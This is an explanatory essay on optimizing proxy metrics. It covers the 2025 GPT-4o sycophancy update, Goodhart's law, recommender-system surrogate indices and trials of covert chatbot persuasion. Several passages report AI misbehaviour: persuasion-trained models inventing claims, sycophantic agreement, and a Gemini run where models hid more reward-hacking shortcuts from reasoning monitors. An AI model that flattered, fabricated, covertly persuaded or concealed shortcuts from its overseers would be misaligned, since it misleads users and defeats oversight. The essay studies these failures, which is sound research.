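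Thirty-eight human participants compared pitches for 49 products, and 56% of their 925 choices favored the trained Llama model. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is calculated as if these choices were independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The participants also didn't buy anything. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize made-up claims, which could reduce the incentive to make them.

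AdLlama was trained on real people's clicks on human-written ads, and advertisers had to approve its suggestions before anyone else saw them. The simulations are therefore only weak evidence about AdLlama's honesty. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether its texts were accurate, and a reward based on clicks is no higher for a true claim than for a false one that attracts as many people.

A later experiment used a setting where made-up claims are easier to identify. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence to persuade a simulated juror to convict. When the juror was hard to persuade, the models made up about one claim per trial before training and more than six after it.

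Training the models to recognize invented claims made them very good at it, but they used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalizing them for each kind of tactic worked better. Both models used fewer than half as many kinds per trial, though they were also less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. But the language model that decided when to apply the penalty also did the final count, so the drop may partly reflect prosecutors learning to use tactics that it didn't recognize.

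## The GPT-4o update trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. Part of the update's training had rewarded responses that users gave a thumbs-up. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and thumbs-up ratings were also among the measures it used to decide whether to release it. This test had the same weakness as Meta's test of its ad-writing model, which was trained on clicks and then judged by clicks.

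AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI writes that besides complimenting users, the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

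### Changes that each looked good

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model. The adjustments considered for April included ones to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

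Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes 2 points off a flattering response, and each of two new signals adds 3. If OpenAI gives one new signal a quarter of the total weight, flattery still lowers the score:

−2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.75

If it adds both, the main reward keeps only half the weight, and flattery raises the score:

−2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5

A developer that tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong with either, but a model trained on both would learn to flatter.

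OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the combined model, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, though some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The small number of users who received the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it.

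The only warning came from staff who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from its evaluations and a user test. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

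OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why more users would not have helped

A user test can catch some of the errors that training introduces. If the automatic scoring had overrated responses that were repetitive or made no sense, users would have given them a thumbs-down. But if people rate flattery too highly, they will make the same mistake in the test as in the training data. A good result then shows that training raised ratings, but it is not independent evidence that the new model is better for its users.

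People do seem to rate flattery highly. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and randomly assigned whether it took their side. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, but it left them less willing to repair the conflict.

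This is a large effect by the standards of advertising. An experiment with about 150 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it, based on a rough calculation from the reported interval. The advertisers at Yahoo! measured sales, the outcome they wanted, but often needed millions of people to find an effect. A developer that relies on ratings can get a clear result from a few hundred people, but that result may favor the worse model.

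OpenAI has not said how large its user test was or how much the ratings improved. Suppose the old version got a thumbs-up in 70% of rated conversations and the new one in 73%. With 5,000 ratings for each, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. With 500,000 for each, it would run from about 2.8 to 3.2. The larger test would measure the change in ratings ten times as precisely, but neither test would show whether people got better advice. A narrow interval would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong measure, whereas Yahoo!'s advertisers could at least see from their wide intervals that their results were uncertain.

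### Goodhart's law in numbers

Under Goodhart's law, optimizing a proxy metric weakens its relation to the goal, even if the proxy was good at the start.

Suppose a user's rating of a response equals its helpfulness plus its flattery, while its true value to the user equals its helpfulness minus its flattery. Before training, helpfulness varies evenly between 0 and 10 and flattery between 0 and 2, and the two are unrelated. Most of the variation in ratings then comes from helpfulness, so the correlation between rating and true value is 0.92. Anyone who checked the ratings at this point would conclude that they were an excellent guide to a response's true value.

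At first, training on the ratings gets rid of unhelpful responses, which is a real improvement. It also teaches the model new ways to flatter. Suppose helpfulness now varies only between 8 and 10, while flattery varies between 0 and 10. Most of the differences in ratings then come from flattery, and the correlation is −0.92.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Flattery | Average rating | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
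| Before training | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 6 | 4 |
| After some training | 8 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 14 | 4 |
| After all possible training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The average rating more than doubles while the average value stays at 4, and further training then makes the responses worse. The correlation changed because the model now produces different responses, not because users changed how they rate them, so a developer can't rely on a check it made before training.

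### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Developers can also lose a useful check by accidentally training on it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

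Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of what an overseer would have seen. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the beginning, it would have mentioned about 89. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported a decline of about a tenth, and one who counted suspicious words would have reported a much larger decline. But the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

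In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear whether the penalty contributed to the 26% rise in shortcuts, since models can learn more of them during ordinary training. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any product. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

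### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

Many researchers assume that training on human preferences makes models sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They compared the versions from before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

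They used three tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often the model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objects. The second measures how often it adopts the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third measures excessive validation in personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

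| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had learned most of their sycophancy earlier, from ordinary text and from example conversations that developers had chosen, so removing human ratings from training would probably not be enough to prevent it. But the study doesn't rule out the thumbs-up reward as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The models in the study learned from prepared datasets, whereas OpenAI added live user ratings to a model already in use, and people noticed the resulting change.

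The amount of bias also depends on who gives the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses were in three datasets of human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots, voters chose the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by annotators in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%.

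The preference for agreeable responses was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had made a valid factual claim. When the user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, the results varied between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 points overall. In the third set, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the margin was only 3 points, compared with 11 overall, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable response. People who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT are probably more like Chatbot Arena's voters, since both are judging responses to their own questions.

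### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as grounds for blocking its release. It committed to blocking releases based on proxy measurements or staff judgment, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early versions, and publish the known limitations of each update.

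Staff judgment matters here because it was the only one of OpenAI's checks that had signaled a problem, and nobody had trained the model to please those testers. The new sycophancy tests will also be useful as long as OpenAI doesn't use them in training. The Gemini run suggests that if OpenAI rewards a model for doing well on them, a good score may mean only that the model has learned how to pass the tests.

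In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Satisfaction over months is harder to win with compliments, but it is still the user's own opinion of the chatbot.

In the statement, OpenAI also promised more personalization, to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. That could help someone who wants blunter answers, but giving a model information about the user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to get them to agree with an invented user. Adding a profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding a past conversation raised the rate even when it came from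 a different invented person, while adding a long piece of analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How common sycophancy is

Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and others from Anthropic, Google and Meta. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

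On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87% in total. The study's best-known finding, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", seems to be the average of the differences for the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47), although the human rate for one set, the Reddit posts, was zero by design.

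For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates leave out every response that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For the median model, only 885 responses to the 3,027 advice requests counted. A model that usually gives balanced answers would still get a high score if most of its other answers sided with the user. The models are from GPT-4o's generation, so the figures may not describe the newest models.

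The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the test. In Yang and colleagues' study, the fully trained SmolLM3 gave up a correct answer 43% of the time but adopted the user's opinion 92% of the time. Small differences in wording also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the first of that study's three tests, cites evidence that models score quite differently when the user's claim is put as a question instead of a statement. It also cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers.

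Most of these tests use another language model to label responses as sycophantic, and researchers have not always checked its labels against people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their model's labels matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts instead from human perceptions, with eight questions that people can use to rate a chatbot's behavior over a whole conversation. Because human ratings are expensive, its developers also had language models apply the scale to 838 conversations.

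### Changes too small for users to notice

ChatGPT's users noticed the April update within days, even though it had done well in evaluations and a user test. By April 30, several journalists had contacted Willison, a software developer and blogger, about stories they wanted to write. A thumbs-up on a single response can't show that the same praise becomes tiresome by the tenth response, or that a friend with a terrible business plan got it too. People who compared conversations could see both. Users can therefore notice a large change in behavior even when no metric detects it.

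That is some reassurance about large changes, but users are less likely to notice small ones. Suppose a chatbot wrongly takes the user's side in 10% of requests for advice. If an update raises this to 30%, someone who asks for advice ten times will, on average, see it happen three times instead of once. If it rises to 11%, a person would have to ask a hundred times to see one extra case, on average, and couldn't tell which one it was. Across 100 million requests, that increase would still mean a million more cases of bad advice.

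A developer that measured the right thing could detect the smaller change. By Lehr's rule, it would need about 15,000 responses from each version for an 80% chance of finding a rise from 10% to 11%. It could generate these without involving any users, whereas advertisers have to wait for real customers to buy something.

The harder problem is grading the responses. A grader that is wrong 8% of the time makes about eight errors per hundred responses, while the developer is looking for one extra case per hundred. If the grader makes the same kinds of errors on both versions, the measured difference will be only somewhat too small. But if the new version has learned to agree with people in ways that the grader overlooks, the measured rate could stay flat or even fall. Small increases can also add up over several updates. Five updates that each added two percentage points would raise the rate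 from 10% to 20%, and users who compared each version with the previous one might never see a change large enough to complain about.

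## Short-term proxies for long-term results in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Its owner usually cares about results that are months away, such as how many people still use the service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities discussed how companies predict such results. Typically, a company has changed its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily users in six months, but has only seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

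Companies rarely run experiments long enough to measure long-term effects. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Even a longer experiment might not detect a change in how many people stay, because a single ranking change usually has a tiny effect on that. ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a recommender that slowly makes people lose patience could pass every test its owner has time to run.

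### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several short-term measures into one estimate of a long-term effect. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and shows who got a new ranking and what they did in the first week, but not what they will do in six months. The second is older records of what people did in one week and again six months later, with no information about the new ranking.

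The company uses the older records to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures. This prediction is the surrogate index. The company then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. For a video service, the model might be

predicted days of use in month six = 2 + 3 × days of use in week one + 0.2 × hours watched in week one

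If the new ranking adds 0.1 days of use and 0.5 hours of watching in week one, the estimated long-term effect is 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.4 days.

The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the new ranking's whole effect passes through the short-term measures. Among people who behaved the same way in week one, those with the new ranking must do as well six months later, on average, as those with the old one. Surrogacy can fail because of something the company didn't measure, such as free time. People with more free time watch more in week one and will probably watch more six months later, so the model may overestimate the effect of an extra hour of watching. The method also assumes that people were assigned to the rankings at random, or in a way that is as good as random, and that the relation between week one and month six is the same in the experiment as in the older records.

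The company can't check surrogacy with these data, because it never sees the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy might fail by any amount and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The company can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how far surrogacy fails, but it has to justify that limit with knowledge from outside the data. In the example, if the part of the effect that bypasses the short-term measures is at most half a day in either direction, the true effect is between about −0.1 and 0.9 days.

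Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a job training program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, the program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The economists set aside Riverside's later results and used records from three other places to predict them. Data from the first year and a half gave an estimate close to the real effect, with a standard error 35% smaller. The test was a little easier because the nine-year average includes that first year and a half.

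The smaller standard error doesn't include any error caused by a failure of surrogacy. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the method's estimates with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The estimates were more precise than the actual results but tended to be too low.

Netflix has tried the method on its own experiments. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that across 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments, predictions made after 14 days agreed with the 63-day results in 95% of cases. The precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the changes the predictions would have approved did not pass on the later results. Agreement can be this much higher than precision if most arms showed no clear effect at either date, since these count as agreements. Noise in the 63-day results probably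 explains some of the disagreements.

### How a better proxy can mean a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a proxy that predicts the outcome very well and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose half of a news app's users are satisfied and half are not, and the app starts to favor sensational headlines.

| Users | Clicks per week, before → after | Still using the app after six months, before → after |
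|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 10 → 12 | 90% → 85% |
| Dissatisfied | 4 → 6 | 40% → 35% |
| Average | 7 → 9 | 65% → 60% |

Before the change, each extra weekly click is associated with a retention rate 8.3 percentage points higher. The surrogate index therefore predicts that two more clicks will raise retention from 65% to about 82%, but retention falls to 60%. Clicks were a sign of satisfaction, and the new headlines raise clicks without making anyone more satisfied. The company could refit its model after the change and still find 8.3 points per click, because satisfied people still click more and stay longer. Even if a proxy predicts which users will stay, that doesn't show what will happen if the company raises the proxy.

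Adding a second measure may improve a short-term proxy. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait ad, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Those people soon leave the advertiser's website, so an index that combines clicks with time spent on the site will probably be more accurate than clicks alone.

The best-known real example comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It first gave each patient a drug and checked that the extra beats became less frequent, then randomly assigned those who had responded to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on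 the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. These drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had reduced the extra beats used as a proxy in practically every patient who took them.

In recommender systems, too, a change's short-term and long-term effects have sometimes pointed in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that protect the quality of its feed, including ones against clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When the search engine Bing deliberately gave people worse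 results, they at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

Most of the workshop's participants considered such reversals rare. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose effect was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, but found none. The participants thought reversals were most likely when a company changes how it judges content quality, shows more ads, asks for more money, or changes prices.

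This is useful evidence about ordinary changes, but companies tend to stop experiments that look bad early on. A company that stopped the YouTube test after three weeks would have recorded a failure and never seen the reversal. The past record is also a poor guide once people or algorithms start looking for ways to raise the proxy, as Goodhart's law predicts. One participant gave the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 are usually active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer have much to do with activity on day 60.

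### Building a proxy from past experiments

A company that has already run many experiments can learn from them which proxies to trust, much as researchers did with Facebook's archive of ad experiments. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, treat each past experiment as a pair of effects, one on the proxy and one on the long-term outcome. They assume that the next experiment will be similar to the earlier ones, as if drawn at random from the same collection, but not that the long-term effect passes through the proxy.

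They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = correlation of the true effects ÷ √(1 + noise)

Here "noise" is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's measured effect, divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. A good proxy therefore has to move in the same direction as the outcome and have low noise.

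The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose true effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.4 with long-term effects, and true effects on days of use have a correlation of 0.8. In a small experiment, the noise might be 0.5 for clicks and 8 for days of use. The proxy quality is then 0.33 for clicks and 0.27 for days of use, so the company should use clicks. An experiment ten times larger divides the noise by ten, which raises the quality to 0.39 for clicks and 0.60 for days of use, so days of use is then much better.

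Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several metrics into one proxy. They first use a statistical model to separate the true effects in past experiments from sampling error. They then choose weights for the metrics the way an investor chooses stocks to get the best return for a given risk, so two metrics with nearly the same information don't both get a large weight. The weights change with the size of each new experiment.

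The researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, tried this on 307 experiments from an industrial recommender, each with about 1 million to 100 million users. They combined three metrics that experts thought relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. On experiments not used for fitting, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. It also scored highest on a separate measure, which counts how often the proxy and the long-term outcome lead to the same clear decision and subtracts how often they lead to opposite ones.

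The gain is real but small. Under the paper's model, a quality of 0.302 means the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method and 58% for the best single metric. These percentages include many experiments with hardly any effect, where the sign matters little, so a company that acts only on clear results should get the sign right more often.

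Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it wants during the experiment, but only roughly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how to combine that noisy measurement with a proxy. In 15 experiments at Netflix, where Chou works, about 60% of the changes significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays, which the company cared about more. With fewer than about two million people per group, the best combination used clicks alone. At five million, it gave clicks and plays roughly equal weight, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90% of the weight.

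Relying on the proxy alone can lead to more mistakes as experiments grow. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome and counted how many a company would approve if it looked only at the proxy. The test's nominal error rate was 5%. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings, with a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, gives an actual error rate of 28% with 1,000 people per group and 45% with 20,000. The rate rises because a change with no effect on the outcome usually still has some effect on the proxy, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect it. About half of these effects are favorable, so the error rate approaches 50%.

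### Noise that looks like agreement

Past experiments can also make a useless proxy look good, because a company measures the proxy and the outcome on the same people. If chance puts a few more heavy users in the treatment group, that group will click more this week and use the service more in six months, so both measured effects will be too high, and both will be too low if the heavy users land in the control group instead. Over many experiments, the two measured effects will therefore be correlated even if none of the changes did anything. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company can check this by shuffling its users at random into pretend treatment and control groups, which will produce strong correlations between metrics without any treatment.

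Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and for measured effects it has two parts:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Suppose a company's ranking changes usually trade clicks against retention, so that their true effects have a correlation of −0.5. In each experiment, the sampling errors have nine times the variance of the true effects, and the errors in the two metrics have a correlation of 0.6, which is about what Tripuraneni and colleagues found for many of their metrics. The measured effects will then have a correlation of

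(−0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 9) ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.49

The company would conclude that clicks were a fairly good proxy for retention, even though raising clicks usually lowers retention. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the company more certain of the measured correlation of 0.49. Making each experiment 100 times larger would bring the measured correlation to −0.41, close to the true value.

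An easier remedy is to split the users of each experiment randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The two halves contain different people, so their sampling errors are unrelated. Chou tried this on the Netflix experiments and it changed the result very little, as expected with millions of people per group. Another remedy is to estimate the covariance of the sampling errors and subtract it, which is in effect what the statistical model of Tripuraneni and colleagues does.

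Subtracting the shared noise gives a better estimate of how good a proxy is, but it can make it harder to tell which of several proxies is best. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, explains this with two proxies, A and B. The true effects of experiments on A have a covariance of 1.0 with their true effects on the outcome, compared with 0.8 for B, so A is better. The shared noise adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the company measures covariances of 2.0 and 1.2, with some error because the number of experiments is limited. Subtracting the shared noise reduces the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves that error unchanged, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to pick A as reliably as before.

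This happens only if better proxies also tend to share more noise with the outcome. Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies for profit. Ranking the candidates by shared noise and by true agreement, which Provenzano measured by splitting users into halves, gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method put two candidates in the right order 82% of the time. A correction that removed all of the shared noise lowered this to 64%, even though it used the exact amount of that noise. The best method corrected only for the noise in the proxy, left the shared noise in place, and ordered the candidates correctly 85% of the time.

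Profit was also very hard to measure. Only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects came from true effects, and the confidence interval for that share included zero. A company with a less noisy outcome or many more experiments would have more reason to subtract. So would a company whose changes often raise clicks but lower sales, because the proxies that share the most noise with the outcome could then be the worst ones. The 69 candidates were far from independent, since 55 were combinations of the other 14. Among those 14, the correlation was 0.50 and its confidence interval included zero. Zalando stopped counting profit four weeks after each experiment, so the study provides little evidence about effects that take six months to appear.

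Another kind of noise makes the surrogate index underestimate effects. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that the treatment changes something the company can't observe, such as satisfaction, and that clicks, visits and hours are each a noisy sign of it. In the simplest version, with k equally noisy proxies, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

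k ÷ (k + noise variance ÷ variance of satisfaction)

If the variance of each proxy's noise is four times that of satisfaction, one proxy recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50% and 36 recover 90%. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps all the proxies but limits their weights. In their simulations with several hidden factors, it did much better than keeping only the ten proxies that seemed most predictive, because some of those had ranked in the top ten by chance.

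Adding proxies averages out their separate errors, but it doesn't solve the problem of the news app's headlines. Lal and colleagues still assume that the treatment affects both the proxies and the outcome only through the hidden state. Sensational headlines raise clicks, visits and time spent without raising satisfaction, so a model that uses all three proxies could be as wrong as one that uses clicks alone.

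Practitioners at the workshop mostly preferred simpler methods. They found it hard to improve on a short-term version of the outcome, such as using days of use in the first week as a proxy for later days of use. They also agreed that a company must run some long experiments to validate any proxy.

### What people use and what they say they want

A company could predict perfectly how much people will use its service next year and still not know whether the service is good for them, because someone may open an app every day for years and wish they didn't. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed users with what those users said they wanted to see. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way.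 In Twitter's own randomized experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed of the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

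| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people in the study slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. A company that judged the algorithm by time spent would have considered it a success and missed these effects.

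The study recorded reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's effect on people who use it for months. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' hostility to the other side over periods of up to three months. The Twitter study's participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

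The researchers then made a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side was about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but there may have been few to choose from, since the algorithm had picked about half of the twenty. In another version, the researchers used hostility to decide between tweets that a person wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgment that hostility is harmful, which they could not have learned from users' clicks or answers.

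## Trials of whether chatbots change opinions and wellbeing

A slight shift in users' opinions or mood, like a small rise in sycophancy, could go unnoticed and still add up across hundreds of millions of people. Several teams have looked for such shifts in randomized experiments on political opinions, loneliness and emotional health.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to take sides on a policy. They built their own chatbot, invited nearly five million registered voters in three states to use it, and enrolled 4,423. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups.

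For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit the conversation, at most once, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else had the ordinary chatbot. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

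The researchers measured opinions with three questions on five-point scales. They also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote, counting support as a yes and any other answer as a no. The table shows how far opinions moved in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
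|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The first interval excludes any effect above about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The second excludes a swing of more than 3.7 points. Both intervals include zero. The researchers call the combined effect statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test (p = 0.025), but none of their seven weekly surveys during the trial showed a significant effect. The trial therefore provides rather weak evidence of an effect, but strong evidence that any effect was small.

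### Why the covert effect was small

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

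The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among people who encountered the argument because of the trial, still far below the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more.

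A chatbot with secret instructions can still change people's opinions. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some people talked to a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest talked to a version that gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was no longer significant.

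The comparison between 1 point and 21 is a little unfair because such effects fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. A planned second survey would have shown how long each effect lasted, but the researchers canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

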